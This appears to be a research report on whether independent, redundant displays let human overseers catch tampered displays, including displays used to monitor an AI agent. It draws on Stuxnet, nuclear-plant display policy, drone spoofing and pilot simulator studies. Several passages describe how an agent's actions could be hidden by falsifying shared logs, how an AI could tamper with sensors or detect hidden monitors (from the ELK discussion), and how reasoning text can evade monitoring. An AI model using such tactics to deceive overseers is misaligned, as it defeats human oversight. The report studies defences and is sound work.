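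Expertise seems to affect how well people understand text compared with graphics, but the effect differs between studies. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) reports that experts understood textual explanations better than graphs, while there was no difference for non-experts. By contrast, lay users did better with text in the experiment by Szymanski and colleagues. The two studies used different graphics, tasks and measures of understanding, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they give designers little guidance.

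*eXplainMR* (2025), a study of ultrasound training, addresses redundancy more directly because some of its text and images conveyed the same guidance. Novices found labelled images more helpful than the equivalent text. More experienced trainees found detailed text redundant and overwhelming, and preferred subtle visual cues. These are trainees' opinions about guiding a probe, so they do not show that the text would make either group catch fewer errors.

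The accuracy of the explanation may also affect which form people favour. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), people rated the usefulness of answers from an information system. On average, visual and textual explanations made no difference to the ratings, but people rated answers higher with visual explanations when the explanations were accurate, and with textual ones when they were flawed. Flaws may have stood out more in the visual version, which would help an overseer, but usefulness ratings can't confirm that.

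*Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* found that people's openness and experience influenced which form of explanation helped them in a geography-guessing task with AI assistance. Letting each overseer choose her own display would suit these differences only if people choose the form they do better with, and Szymanski and colleagues' participants would have chosen wrongly. The company in the running example could instead test its overseer on past runs with known errors to see which display helps her find more of the errors.

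## When can redundant reports reveal a tampered display, and when can they not?

Most of the experiments with sight, touch and sound used displays that worked as intended. An overseer may also face a tampered display, which someone or something has deliberately made to show false information. A second report can reveal the tampering only if the tampering did not affect that report too.

Suppose again that the agent opens the payroll folder and someone wants to hide this from the overseer. Her log window, chart and wristband all draw on the agent's log. That log and the file server's own record work like two separate sensors.

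| What the tamperer alters | What the overseer gets | Do the reports disagree? | Can she tell which is false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart only | A grey chart, but a log entry marked "outside" and a vibration | Yes | Probably: the chart should match the log, and two displays contradict it |
| The agent's log, when she has no other source | No log entry, a grey chart and no vibration | No | No: nothing looks wrong |
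| The agent's log, when she can also see the server's record | Three normal displays, but the server shows an access to payroll | Yes | Not from the two records alone |
| The agent's log and the server's record | No sign of the access anywhere | No, if the tamperer makes them match | No |

A mismatch between copies is stronger evidence of a fault than a mismatch between independent sources. The chart and the log window both display the same log, so if they disagree, something has gone wrong between the log and the screen. The log and the server's record are independent, so they can differ even when nothing is wrong.

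Copies of a falsified log agree with one another, which may make the overseer more confident in the falsehood. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent will leave its task today, and the log fails to record one in ten such lapses. If her chart stays grey all day, she should lower her estimate to about 1.1%. If she treats the chart, the log window and the wristband as three separate pieces of evidence, she will lower it to about 0.01%. The correct figure is still about 1.1%, because all three depend on the same log and miss the same lapses. The green ticks in the Magentic-UI study may have misled people in a similar way, since they repeated the agent's own claims.

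### Noticing a conflict and settling it

If only the server's record shows an access to payroll, someone may have erased a real access from the log, or planted a false one in the server's record to get the agent shut down. The overseer would see the same mismatch either way. To settle the matter, she needs to know something else, such as which record is harder to alter or whether a payroll clerk noticed anything odd. (She also has to notice the mismatch in the first place, which researchers have tested with drone operators and airline pilots.)

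When pausing the agent would do little harm, an overseer can pause it before she knows which report to trust, then investigate. In other settings, a wrong response may itself cause harm. MITRE's *Manipulation of View* (2020), an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, warns that operators who see false information may issue commands that cause faults or catastrophic failures. In a nuclear plant, for example, a false display could lead an operator to turn off safety equipment that had started automatically and was still needed.

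A third report may break the tie. If the overseer has three yes-or-no reports and goes with the majority, one false report can't mislead her. But if two are false, they must agree with each other, so they outvote the true one. She would need five reports to withstand two false ones.

She also has to count sources rather than displays. If someone has falsified the agent's log, her log window, chart and wristband all show the same false information because they draw on that log, and only the server's record contradicts it. A vote among the displays would favour the falsehood three to one, although each side has only one source.

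Measurements of different facts can also expose tampering if they constrain one another. For instance, if the agent copied the payroll files to an outside address, the company's network traffic would rise even if the log showed nothing. *Development of a method for securing the operator's situation awareness* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to replay attacks on nuclear plants, in which an attacker records normal readings and later substitutes them for the real ones. The old readings may conflict with any that are still live and so expose the attack, but it stays hidden if the attacker replaces every reading.

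Their method uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each reading from a model of the plant and compares the prediction with the actual reading. Their version gives less weight to readings that are far from their predictions. This lets it estimate the plant's true state as well as detect a conflict, because the model provides a third source of evidence. The method worked in a case study that connected control hardware to a simulation, but Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker has imperfect knowledge of the plant and can reach only some of its systems. An attacker who knew enough could calculate how the sabotage would change each reading and subtract that change, so that the readings still matched the predictions.

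False readings are harder to notice than missing ones. In 2003, a computer worm left the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in the United States without safety-related information for five hours. Operators can see that a reading is missing, even if they blame a poor network connection, but a plausible false reading doesn't alert them to a problem.

### What shared causes do to the odds

Engineers often justify a second channel by multiplying probabilities. Suppose each of two channels gives a false report with probability 0.01. If the errors are independent, both reports are false with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

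Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as an error in software they share. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.001, and each channel fails separately with probability 0.009. The probability that both are false is then about

0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 0.0011

This is roughly eleven times the figure for independent channels, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding a third channel with the same weakness hardly helps:

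| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels, both false | Three channels, all false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 0.0010 |
| All | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When 10% of failures are shared, adding a third channel lowers the probability by less than 10%. Keeping two channels and reducing the shared portion to 1% lowers it by more than 80%. A designer who can afford only one improvement would therefore do better to separate the existing channels than to add another.

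These numbers are only illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), warns that digital systems may fail together if they contain identical software, have identical designs or interact in ways nobody has identified. It adds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such failures are. One method in the guidance avoids this problem by assuming that the common failure has a probability of 1 and calculating how much the plant's risk would rise.

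### When an adversary chooses what to falsify

Multiplying the two failure rates is even less reliable when someone causes the failures on purpose. An attacker who has erased the payroll access from the agent's log has a strong reason to erase it from the server's record as well. Suppose an attacker falsifies the log on 1% of days, and on half of those days also falsifies the server's record. Both records are then false on 0.5% of days, fifty times the 0.01% expected if each failed independently on 1% of days. The risk depends on whether one person or program can alter both records, which past failure rates don't show.

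An attacker also chooses when the display fails. If the agent leaves its task on 1 day in 100 and the chart breaks down by accident on 1 day in 100, the two coincide on about 1 day in 10,000. An attacker covering up for the agent makes them coincide every time. A display that has been accurate for months may therefore be false on the day the agent leaves its task.

Stuxnet, malware aimed at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant in Iran, is the best-known example. Langner (2013) analysed the code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* and found two attacks on the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich the uranium. The earlier attack closed valves to trap gas in the centrifuges and raise the pressure inside them. The malware first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it closed the valves.

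The controller's own program received these false readings and would have passed them to the screens in the control room. The readings would have misled both the operators and any alarm software. A second screen or a tone for high pressure would not have helped if it relied on the same readings.

Other equipment could have revealed the attack. Separate pressure controllers were meant to open exhaust valves if the pressure rose too high. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the malware changed the controllers' calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal. The malware also had to compromise the sensors where gas entered and left the group of centrifuges, because the blocked flow would otherwise have caused abnormal readings and an alarm. The attackers had evidently worked out which measurements would contradict the false ones.

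The later attack changed the centrifuges' speed. Langner found that it only suspended the controller's normal program, although many accounts claim that it also replayed recordings. With the program suspended, the speeds in the controller's memory stopped updating, so any screen that displayed them would have stayed at the last normal values. This would have looked right because the speed is normally constant, but it is unclear whether the plant displayed the speed at all.

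The attack first raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop before speeding them up again. Langner argues that staff in the hall could have heard this second change if they had taken off their protective headsets. The sound was an independent source because it came straight from the machines without passing through the controller, but it could help only someone who was in the hall and listening.

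Langner's analysis shows what the attackers intended the code to do, but not how the operators reacted. He notes that there is no information about how many controllers the malware infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

MITRE's *Manipulation of Control* recommends using a separate communications channel to check data from the main one. In the running example, the overseer would need to receive the server's record through a route that the agent and its logging software can't reach. If the record appears in the same monitoring window as the log, someone who controls that window can falsify both.

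### Independent displays in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear plants can have a shared weak point similar to the agent's log. Lee and colleagues explain that an information processing system handles the digital readings before they reach the operators' consoles and the large display panels. An attacker who compromised that system could falsify readings on both.

US policy on digital safety systems addresses such weak points by requiring the main control room to have displays and controls "independent and diverse" from the digital system, so that operators can monitor the plant and start the most important safety functions by hand. In current reactors, these functions include controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core. An applicant may propose a different approach if the plant's design is equally safe.

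Diversity protects against some failures that independence alone does not. Two displays may have separate sensors and cables but run the same software, so one programming error can make both wrong. The NRC's test is whether the second display is unlikely to suffer from the same failure as the first. Staff who review an application also check where the manual controls connect to the safety equipment, which should be beyond any equipment that the common failure could affect, so that an operator's command still gets through.

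The guidance calls for only a minimum set of independent displays, enough for operators to control the critical functions, rather than a duplicate of the whole control room. These displays don't have to meet the highest safety grade. A company could take the same approach with its job-application agent by keeping an independent record of only the payroll folder and outgoing email, where a hidden mistake would do the most harm.

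This policy covers hidden design defects, not attacks. A display with different software and wiring would probably also make an attack harder, because the attacker would need a second way in. But when engineers judge whether two displays could share a programming error, they don't check whether the same technician has the password to both.

### Reports that the AI system writes itself

AI systems can easily produce several reports of their own behaviour. At the end of the day, the job-application agent might write a summary of its work, draw a chart of the folders it opened and explain how it chose the shortlist. The agent produced all three reports, so they are not independent sources. If it leaves the payroll folder out of one, deliberately or by mistake, the folder may be missing from the others too.

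The reports might still contradict one another if the agent makes a careless error, which would be worth investigating. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are true. A second AI model asked to summarise the agent's log can't report an access that the log leaves out. To get an independent chart, the company has to draw it from the server's record.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can monitor this text. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the text became a less reliable monitoring signal in the company's newest model. The evidence came largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring.

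### Would more sensors be enough?

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, that adding sensors the system doesn't control is worth doing but is not a complete solution. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera in the vault would show after each of many possible sequences of actions, then carries out one whose predicted picture looks good to people. People judge only the picture because the actions are too complicated for anyone to follow.

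Some action sequences produce a good picture by keeping the diamond safe, and others by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera. The system's search scores only the picture, so it can't distinguish between them. It could select a sequence that tampers even if nobody had given the system the aim of deceiving people.

Adding a second camera rules out plans that fool only the first. The system then searches among plans that look good on both cameras, and some of these may fool both. The same applies to a third camera or a weight sensor, as long as the system can predict what each will show and find a way to make it look right. Extra sensors make such plans harder to find, but every sensor will miss any tampering that still gets through.

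Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on extra sensors. The approach may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and they want methods that work even in the worst case. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

One proposal is to ask the system directly. If it correctly predicts that tampering will make the camera show a diamond, its calculations must contain information about the tampering. Researchers could add a component, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The training would use simple cases where people are sure of the answer, in the hope that the reporter would also answer correctly in cases that people can't judge.

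Two different reporters could give the same answers in training. A "direct translator" would report what the system's own calculations imply about the diamond. A "human simulator" would report what a person would believe after seeing the camera picture. In simple cases, the person is right and the answers match. If the tampering is good enough to fool a person, the direct translator would report that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator would report that it is still there. Only the direct translator's answer would add information that the camera lacks, because the human simulator's is based on the same false picture.

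One researcher replied that overseers could keep some sensors secret. The system would learn to predict what the known cameras show, and overseers would check its work with a hidden camera, which would expose a plan that fooled only the known ones. This check doesn't require anyone to understand the system's calculations.

In response, the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* points out that the system might discover the hidden sensor, or infer its existence from people's past actions. If the company in the running example rebukes the agent's developers each time the server's record shows a lapse, and the developers retrain the agent accordingly, the agent may learn to behave as if the server is recording it. It might then stay out of the payroll folder, as the company wants, or find a way in that the server doesn't record.

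Another suggestion is to have the system predict what an imaginary sensor of any type, in any position, would show. But if the system would have found and altered a real sensor in that position, the altered reading is arguably the correct prediction. People could also run new experiments after the system has acted, such as X-raying the vault, but these could fail if the system has tampered with the equipment that records the results. If the system designs the experiment, it could produce convincing signs of tampering where there had been none.

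The Alignment Research Center claims only that these failures are possible and does not estimate how likely they are, so the two sides are partly answering different questions. Someone who wants a guarantee against any future system can't get it from sensors alone. The company with the job-application agent needs to know only whether this agent, with its permissions, can find and alter the server's record. The company can investigate this by checking who has access to the server and by having a tester try to open the payroll folder without leaving a trace in either record.

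## Can people catch a false display by comparing it with an independent one?

People can often catch a false display if something prompts them to compare it with an independent one, or if they would look at the independent one anyway. The best evidence comes from two simulator experiments, neither of which involved an AI system. In one, people supervising drones compared a map that might be false with a live camera feed. In the other, airline pilots received false landing guidance, false collision alerts and false warnings that they were about to hit the ground.

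### Comparing a map with a camera

Many drones work out their position from GPS satellite signals. In a GPS spoofing attack, someone transmits counterfeit signals that send the drone off course and make it report a false position to the operator's map. The drone's camera doesn't use GPS and still shows the ground actually below, so it is an independent source as long as the attacker hasn't also tampered with the video.

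*Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection* (Zhu, Elfar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people could use the camera to catch spoofing. At Duke University, 36 people aged 19 to 34 supervised simulated drones. They had to count road junctions when a drone reached its target, steer the drones around hazard areas that appeared and disappeared at random, and decide whether an attacker had taken control of a drone. Each person completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and six warnings of possible attacks and the other with six drones and nine warnings. They had a tutorial and a practice session beforehand, but no special training in spotting attacks.

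In each simulated attack, the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off course. A warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds later, as if from an automatic detector. Seven of the 15 warnings were false alarms. To check a warning, participants could open the drone's camera view and compare it with the drone's position on the map. They could also send the drone towards a distinctive junction or stretch of coast, where a mismatch would be easier to see. If they decided the drone had been hacked, they could override it and send it home.

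Participants judged 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false warnings correctly. Their hit rate was therefore 78% and their false-alarm rate 16%. (The paper reverses the usual labels, calling the missed attacks false positives.) Their sensitivity was

*d'* = *z*(0.78) − *z*(0.16) ≈ 0.77 + 0.99 ≈ 1.77

This is a little below the *d'* of 2 in Stanislaw and Todorov's example. Participants were slightly reluctant to call a drone hacked. A person with the same sensitivity who was equally likely to make either kind of error would be right about 81% of the time. The sensitivity estimate pools answers from people who differed in skill, so it may not describe a typical participant. Participants made no mistakes in 23 of the 72 sessions, and 12 people lost at least one drone to an attacker.

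If the map gave no hint of an attack, people without the camera could only have guessed, and their *d'* would have been about 0. That assumption is reasonable, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it by removing the camera. They also told participants which drone to check and when. An operator without a warning has to suspect the map before she compares it with anything, and the experiment deliberately left out that step.

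### When most warnings are false

When a participant judged a drone to be hacked, it really was hacked about 85% of the time. Out of every 15 warnings, participants caught 78% of the 8 real attacks, or 6.24 on average, and raised false alarms about 16% of the 7 normal drones, or 1.12:

6.24 / (6.24 + 1.12) ≈ 0.85

The 85% depends on the share of warnings that are real, which the experimenters set at just over half. Outside the laboratory, attacks may be so rare that nearly every warning is false. Suppose only 1 warning in 100 is real and operators keep the same hit and false-alarm rates. Out of 10,000 warnings, 100 are real, and operators catch 78 of them. They also judge 1,584 of the 9,900 normal drones to be hacked, so only 78 of their 1,662 "hacked" verdicts are right, or about 5%.

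| Share of warnings that are real | Chance that a drone judged hacked really is | Chance that a drone judged normal is hacked |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (the experiment) | 85% | 23% |
| 10% | 35% | 2.8% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 0.3% |

The check may still be worthwhile. If operators recalled every drone that had a warning, they would recall all 9,900 normal drones. If they check first, they recall only 1,584 of them, but they leave 22 of the 100 hacked drones under the attacker's control. Whether this is better depends on how bad a needless recall is compared with losing a drone.

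Operators would probably not keep the same rates, though. After dozens of false warnings, they might demand stronger evidence before calling a drone hacked. If they became stricter by one standard deviation and their sensitivity stayed the same, their false-alarm rate would fall to about 2%, and 15% of their "hacked" verdicts would be right. But they would catch only 41% of the attacks.

A second operator's opinion would help more, if the operators' mistakes were unrelated. Each "hacked" verdict would then multiply the odds of an attack by 0.78/0.16, or about 4.9. When 1 warning in 100 is real, one such verdict would raise the probability of an attack to about 5%, two to 19% and three to 54%. But if the camera happens to show a road that looks like the one on the map, several operators may well make the same mistake.

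The overseer of the job-application agent would have an easier comparison to make than someone trying to recognise a road from the air, because the file server's record either lists an access to payroll or doesn't. A program could compare the two records for her. But the records can also differ for innocent reasons. If these are much more common than tampering, most of the mismatches she investigates will be innocent, however accurately she reads the records.

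### What made the checks easier or harder

Supervising six drones instead of three did not measurably change how accurately participants judged warnings or counted junctions. But average total damage from hazard areas rose from 9.6 to 31.4, when it would have been about 19 if each drone had fared as well as before. Participants probably let their steering slip to keep up with the other two tasks. Each person judged only 15 warnings, however, so a modest loss of accuracy in judging them could have gone undetected.

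Participants who took longer over the checks were right less often (a correlation of −0.375, p = 0.001). Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that early detection is better, but people also take longer over difficult cases, so hurrying would not necessarily have made anyone more accurate. The evidence is also weaker than the p-value suggests, because the calculation appears to treat the 72 sessions as coming from 72 different people.

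Participants who spent longer counting junctions also judged fewer warnings correctly (a correlation of −0.275, p = 0.019), perhaps because they had less time left for checking. People with more video game experience did better, although only two of the 36 participants played every day.

Accuracy may also have depended on which landmarks participants used. They used distinctive road patterns in 59% of their checks, and changes of terrain, such as a coastline, or unusual buildings in the rest. They were right 86% of the time with roads, 80% with terrain and 81% with buildings. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, a 2019 follow-up by Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, gives a slightly lower figure of 85% for roads, based on 641 checks by the same 36 people. Participants chose their own landmarks, so they may have used roads when the comparison was already easy.

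Some drivers also detected a false GPS position by looking at the road. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2018) studied whether an attacker could manipulate car navigation without arousing suspicion. Choosing a false position at random works poorly because it can easily trigger contradictory directions. According to the news site Threatpost, one driver in the study was on a highway with a petrol station on his right, while his map showed a local road with no petrol station nearby. He then checked the street signs and found that the names didn't match either. Another driver noticed the same mismatch between a highway and a local road. Both drivers could see the contradiction while driving, without having to open a separate display window.

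Different ways of checking may work about equally well. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) analysed how the drone operators checked, using a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that infers unseen stages of a person's work from the sequence of their actions. They found two main strategies, which did not differ significantly in how often they led to a correct verdict. Designers therefore have little reason to make every operator follow the same routine, although a small study can easily miss a real difference.

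### Choosing when and where to check

The simulated attacks were crude. The drones turned by at least 30 degrees, and people can detect a change of direction of about 1.8 degrees on average. An attacker could instead introduce small errors that grow too slowly for automatic detectors to catch. Elfar and colleagues asked how an operator and a drone could work together to detect such an attack.

They modelled the problem as a game on a 10-by-10 grid. On each turn, the drone moves in one of eight compass directions, and the attacker can leave the move alone or shift it to an adjacent direction, such as from north to north-east or north-west. The drone has only its own estimate of its position. From time to time, the operator compares the camera picture with the map, and her chance of being right depends on how different the real and reported places look.

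To estimate that chance, Elfar and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of places and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how similar each pair looked. They then trained a program to predict the ratings from the roads, terrain and landmarks in each place. Finally, they searched for routes and checking times that would avoid hazards and give the operator the best guaranteed chance of a correct verdict, whatever the attacker did.

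The longer the drone flew without a check, the lower its guaranteed chance of reaching the target, probably because the attacker had time to reach more places, including some that looked like the reported one. On the mission tested, the operator needed more than four checks to guarantee any chance of success against the worst possible attack. Checking early and flying over places that are hard to confuse may therefore be as important as having a camera.

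These results depend on a simplified model of the operator, which ignores her skill and workload and assumes that repeating a check doesn't affect her chance of being right. In practice, someone who has mistaken one road for another may do so again when she looks at the same picture. People also rated still images, which is easier than judging a moving picture while supervising several drones.

A small test with people supported the suggested routes, but only in one of two groups. Participants saw a picture of the target and one picture from each of two routes, and chose the one they were less likely to confuse with the target. In one group, people tended to choose places on the route that the model scored as safer. The other group showed no clear preference, and its members explained that they had not had time to look at both pictures.

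### A false path to the runway

Airline pilots compare their instruments with an independent view of the runway on almost every landing. The Instrument Landing System guides them with two radio signals. The localizer keeps the aircraft in line with the runway, and the glideslope guides it down to the touchdown zone, usually at an angle of 3 degrees. Neither signal is protected against forgery, so an attacker with the right equipment could transmit a false glideslope.

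Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, tested how pilots would react to attacks. At Oxford, 30 pilots with current or recent Airbus A320 qualifications flew a simulator that ran on two gaming computers. Each pilot flew a half-hour route once to get used to the controls, then three more times with a different attack on each flight. Everyone faced the attacks in the same order. Each pilot flew alone, while the experimenter pressed buttons at the pilot's request and acted as air traffic control.

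The false glideslope led to a point 2.05 kilometres too far along the runway, which put the aircraft 352 feet (107 metres) too high all the way down. A pilot who followed it to the ground might not have had enough runway left to stop. The attack set off no alarm. The instruments indicated that the aircraft was on the correct path, and it descended at a normal rate.

Lights beside the runway gave a different indication. They appear red or white depending on the angle from which the pilot sees them. Two red and two white lights mean the aircraft is on the correct path, and four white lights mean it is too high. Pilots see the lights directly, so a false radio signal can't change them.

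The lights become more useful as the aircraft gets closer. The aircraft was always 352 feet too high, but this error became a larger share of the correct height as the aircraft descended. At 2,000 feet, it should have been at 1,648 feet, so it was about a fifth too high. At 930 feet, it should have been at 578 feet and was 61% too high. Many pilots said everything seemed fine at first and the problem became more obvious when the lights came into view.

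All 30 pilots realised on the first approach that something was wrong. Of these, 26 abandoned the landing at an average height of 930 feet, a little over a minute before touchdown at the usual rate of descent. The other four could see the runway well enough to correct their height and land.

We can't tell how much of this success was due to the lights, because pilots could also compare their height with the figures on the approach chart, and Smith and colleagues did not include a flight with the lights switched off. Several pilots said that the attack would be harder to notice in poor visibility, when they might see the runway only at the last moment. They also worried about a false path that ended before the runway. It could look normal until very late, leaving the aircraft at risk of landing short.

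The pilots drew different conclusions about which signals they could still trust. On their next approach, eight of the 26 kept using the localizer because they thought only the glideslope was faulty. Nine switched to a GPS approach, six relied on what they could see, two asked a controller for radar guidance, and one used another type of radio beacon. Three of the 26 abandoned a second approach before landing on the third. The pilots could tell from the lights that they were too high, but not whether the cause was a fault or an attack, or which other systems it had affected. An attacker who had also falsified the localizer could have misled the eight pilots who kept using it.

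All 30 trained pilots detected the problem, which is impressive, but the advertisements for the study mentioned aviation cyber security, so they expected some kind of interference, though they did not know what it would be or when. Smith and colleagues accept that this may have made them more alert than usual. On the other hand, a real crew has a second pilot who might have noticed the problem sooner.

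Smith and colleagues also do not report how often pilots doubted a genuine glideslope, so we can't calculate the false-alarm rate or *d'*. Pilots who expect an attack may abandon some good landings.

The pilots had to look at the runway to land, so they needed no prompt to check the lights. The job-application agent's overseer has no such reason to open the file server's record, so the company could show her both records together at a point where she has to stop anyway, such as when she approves the shortlist.

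### False alerts that pilots had to obey

The other two attacks produced alarms. In these cases, recognising a false alarm and deciding to ignore it turned out to be different matters.

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to calculate whether any will come too close. It first draws the pilot's attention to the other aircraft. If the danger increases, it instructs the pilot to climb, descend or hold the current vertical speed, and the pilot must comply within seconds. Nothing in the radio messages proves who sent them, so an attacker can fake an aircraft. In the simulator, the attacker tried to trigger ten alerts on each flight.

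Most of the pilots realised that the other aircraft did not exist. Some noticed that it moved strangely or that air traffic control could not see it. Others were suspicious because they received so many alerts, when they would normally get one a year at most. Air traffic control was the only separate source of information about the same aircraft. The other clues came from the false alerts themselves, and a more careful attacker could have avoided them by inventing one aircraft that behaved normally.

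Air traffic control may not always provide an independent check either, because some of its radar also relies on replies from aircraft. Researchers have studied how an attacker could forge those replies, which might make a false aircraft appear on the controller's screen as well as the pilot's.

The pilots also couldn't quickly tell whether an alert was false by looking out of the window. Seeing no aircraft is only weak evidence of a false alert, because people often overlook aircraft or take a long time to spot them. Helleberg and Wickens's flight instructors took half a minute or more on average, which is too long for a pilot who must act within seconds.

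All but one of the pilots followed the instructions for as long as the system issued them. Those who reduced the alerts had obeyed an average of four or five instructions before doing so. By the end of the flight, 15 of the 30 had set the system to show nearby traffic without giving instructions, and 11 had switched it to standby, which turned it off. The other four left it fully on. Three of them suspected the alerts were false but thought it too risky to turn them down, and the fourth did not know this was possible in the simulator.

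The false alerts could therefore do harm even after the pilots had recognised them. While the system was on, the attacker could make the aircraft climb or descend. Six pilots also changed course or height more than the system required, and at least two returned to the departure airport (the paper's table gives two, its discussion four). Turning the instructions off ended the attacker's influence but also removed the pilot's protection against a real collision.

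In the third attack, a false signal made the ground seem to be approaching rapidly. The Ground Proximity Warning System measures the aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. When the aircraft was about 500 feet above the ground on its approach to Birmingham, the system sounded an alarm for the pilot to pull up. On each later approach, the alarm started 250 feet higher than on the one before.

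Twenty pilots obeyed the first alarm and climbed away. They usually reacted within 100 feet of the alarm starting and described the response as automatic. The other ten continued to land, and seven of them had identified the alarm as false. Pilots may ignore this alarm below 1,000 feet if they are completely certain of their position. Good weather made that easier, and five pilots gave it as a reason for continuing.

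The 20 pilots who climbed away may have been just as good at recognising a false alarm as the others. A pilot loses little by obeying a false alarm. Smith and colleagues estimate that an abandoned landing costs about $77 in extra fuel for a Boeing 737, plus $139 for the second approach, although the delay adds to this. Ignoring a genuine alarm could destroy the aircraft, so it makes sense to climb first and compare the alarm with other evidence afterwards, even if the alarm is probably false.

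Before the second approach, 11 of the 20 pilots switched the system off. Eight others landed with the alarm sounding, and one climbed away again, then switched the system off before a third approach. Most of the pilots who switched it off said they were sure of their position, so they did not consider it an undue risk. The simulated airport was in fairly flat country, and some of them had landed there in real life. The same decision would be more dangerous among mountains, where a pilot might need the system soon afterwards.

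The runway lights had to show pilots a glideslope error that nothing else was signalling, whereas pilots who received a false alarm needed evidence strong enough to justify ignoring an urgent instruction. If the job-application agent's overseer receives a false alert that the agent has opened the payroll folder, a normal entry in the server's record may not be enough to reassure her. She would also need to know that the server records every access and that nobody can delete an entry.

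### The lack of a direct test

Nobody appears to have published an experiment, with or without an AI system, that varies the number of independent displays while one display is false. Researchers would need such an experiment to find out whether redundancy protects people from a false display.

The Duke and Oxford experiments can't show how much an independent source helps people catch a false display. Every drone operator had one camera, so the experiment had no comparison group with no camera or with two independent sources. The pilots had different independent evidence in each attack, but the attacks also differed in urgency, the rules for responding and whether an alarm sounded. If pilots dealt more easily with a false glideslope than with a false collision alert, the runway lights are only one possible reason.

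Experiments with less obvious attacks might also give less encouraging results. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers tested whether pilots would notice six kinds of attack on navigation and flight-management systems. The pilots identified most of the attacks during the flight but missed some.

In theory, a second independent source could help the drone operators considerably. If it were as informative as the camera, its errors were unrelated to the camera's, and operators combined the two ideally, their *d'* would rise from 1.77 to 2.50 by the formula for combined evidence. They could then catch about 93% of attacks instead of 78%, with no more false alarms.

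An independent display could help them if they missed attacks because the camera picture was ambiguous. But if they were too busy to look at the camera properly, they probably would not have had time for another display either.

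## What do overseers do when they suspect that a display is false?

People who see an odd reading usually blame a technical fault or their own mistake. In the few experiments with pilots, air traffic controllers and nuclear operators, participants seldom seem to have thought of tampering until someone mentioned it or the signs became obvious. Once they suspected an attack, some began to doubt other readings as well. These experiments had between two and 22 participants each, so they can show that a reaction happens but not how common it is.

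### From an odd reading to a verdict

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018) describe the process with a model that Grazioli published in 2004 to explain how internet users detect deception. It has four steps:

- Activation: a person compares what she sees with what she expects, and a mismatch draws her attention.
- Hypothesis generation: she thinks of possible explanations for the mismatch.
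- Hypothesis evaluation: she tests each explanation against what she knows of the field, then accepts or rejects it.
- Global assessment: she combines the explanations she has accepted and decides whether the information is deceptive.

If the file server's record shows that the job-application agent accessed payroll but the agent's log doesn't, the overseer will notice a problem only if she expects the two to match. She might then suspect that the clocks differ or that the server counted a file preview as an access. She can test the first explanation by looking for the same access a few minutes earlier or later in the log. But if it never occurs to her that someone might have edited the log, she can't reach that conclusion, however carefully she tests the other two.

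Gontar and colleagues treat hypothesis generation as the key step. Pilots have checklists for a leaking hydraulic system and can predict what will fail next. During a cyberattack, however, they don't know which readings to trust or whether another problem will follow, and they have no experience of real attacks. The model ends with people's judgment of whether the display is false and doesn't predict what they will do next.

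### A false needle in the cockpit

Gontar and colleagues had 22 pilots fly a simulated approach to Munich by hand to test how they react to a false display. The pilots had to turn left 3.8 nautical miles before a radio beacon. For about half of them, a simulated attack made the needle that points to the beacon swing round when they were still 8 miles away, as if they had just flown over it. A pilot who believed the needle would think he had missed his turn. The distance display, which the attack apparently did not affect, should still have shown 8 miles.

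Each pilot flew five times, and the analysis used two of those flights. On one of the two, an air traffic controller told the pilot beforehand that a suspected cyber-attack might have compromised the aircraft's systems. The controller then ruled out further radio contact, so the pilot couldn't ask which systems. Pilots whose needle worked normally got the same message, which for them was a false alarm.

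| Situation | Workload (0–100) | Pilots who turned at the wrong point |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 24 | 0 of 11 |
| No attack, false warning | 37 | 3 of 11 |
| Attack, no warning | 49 | 6 of 10 |
| Attack, warning | 42 | 3 of 10 |

In a study by Gontar and colleagues, more than half of the pilots who were attacked without a warning followed the false needle. The researchers had told them that the study was about cockpit design, so unlike the Oxford pilots, who all noticed the false glideslope, they had no hint that it was about cyber security.

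Unwarned pilots under attack also reported twice the workload of those with a normal needle, and they trusted the aircraft's systems less (3.95 against 5.49 on a scale from 1 to 7). More dangerously, eye-tracking showed that in the 25 seconds after the needle swung, the attacked pilots spent 35% of their viewing time on the basic flying instruments, such as speed and altitude, compared with 60% for unwarned pilots who were not under attack. They looked more at the navigation instruments (47% against 27%). The attack hadn't affected the basic instruments, which a pilot flying by hand needs, so a false display can do harm by drawing attention away from displays that still work.

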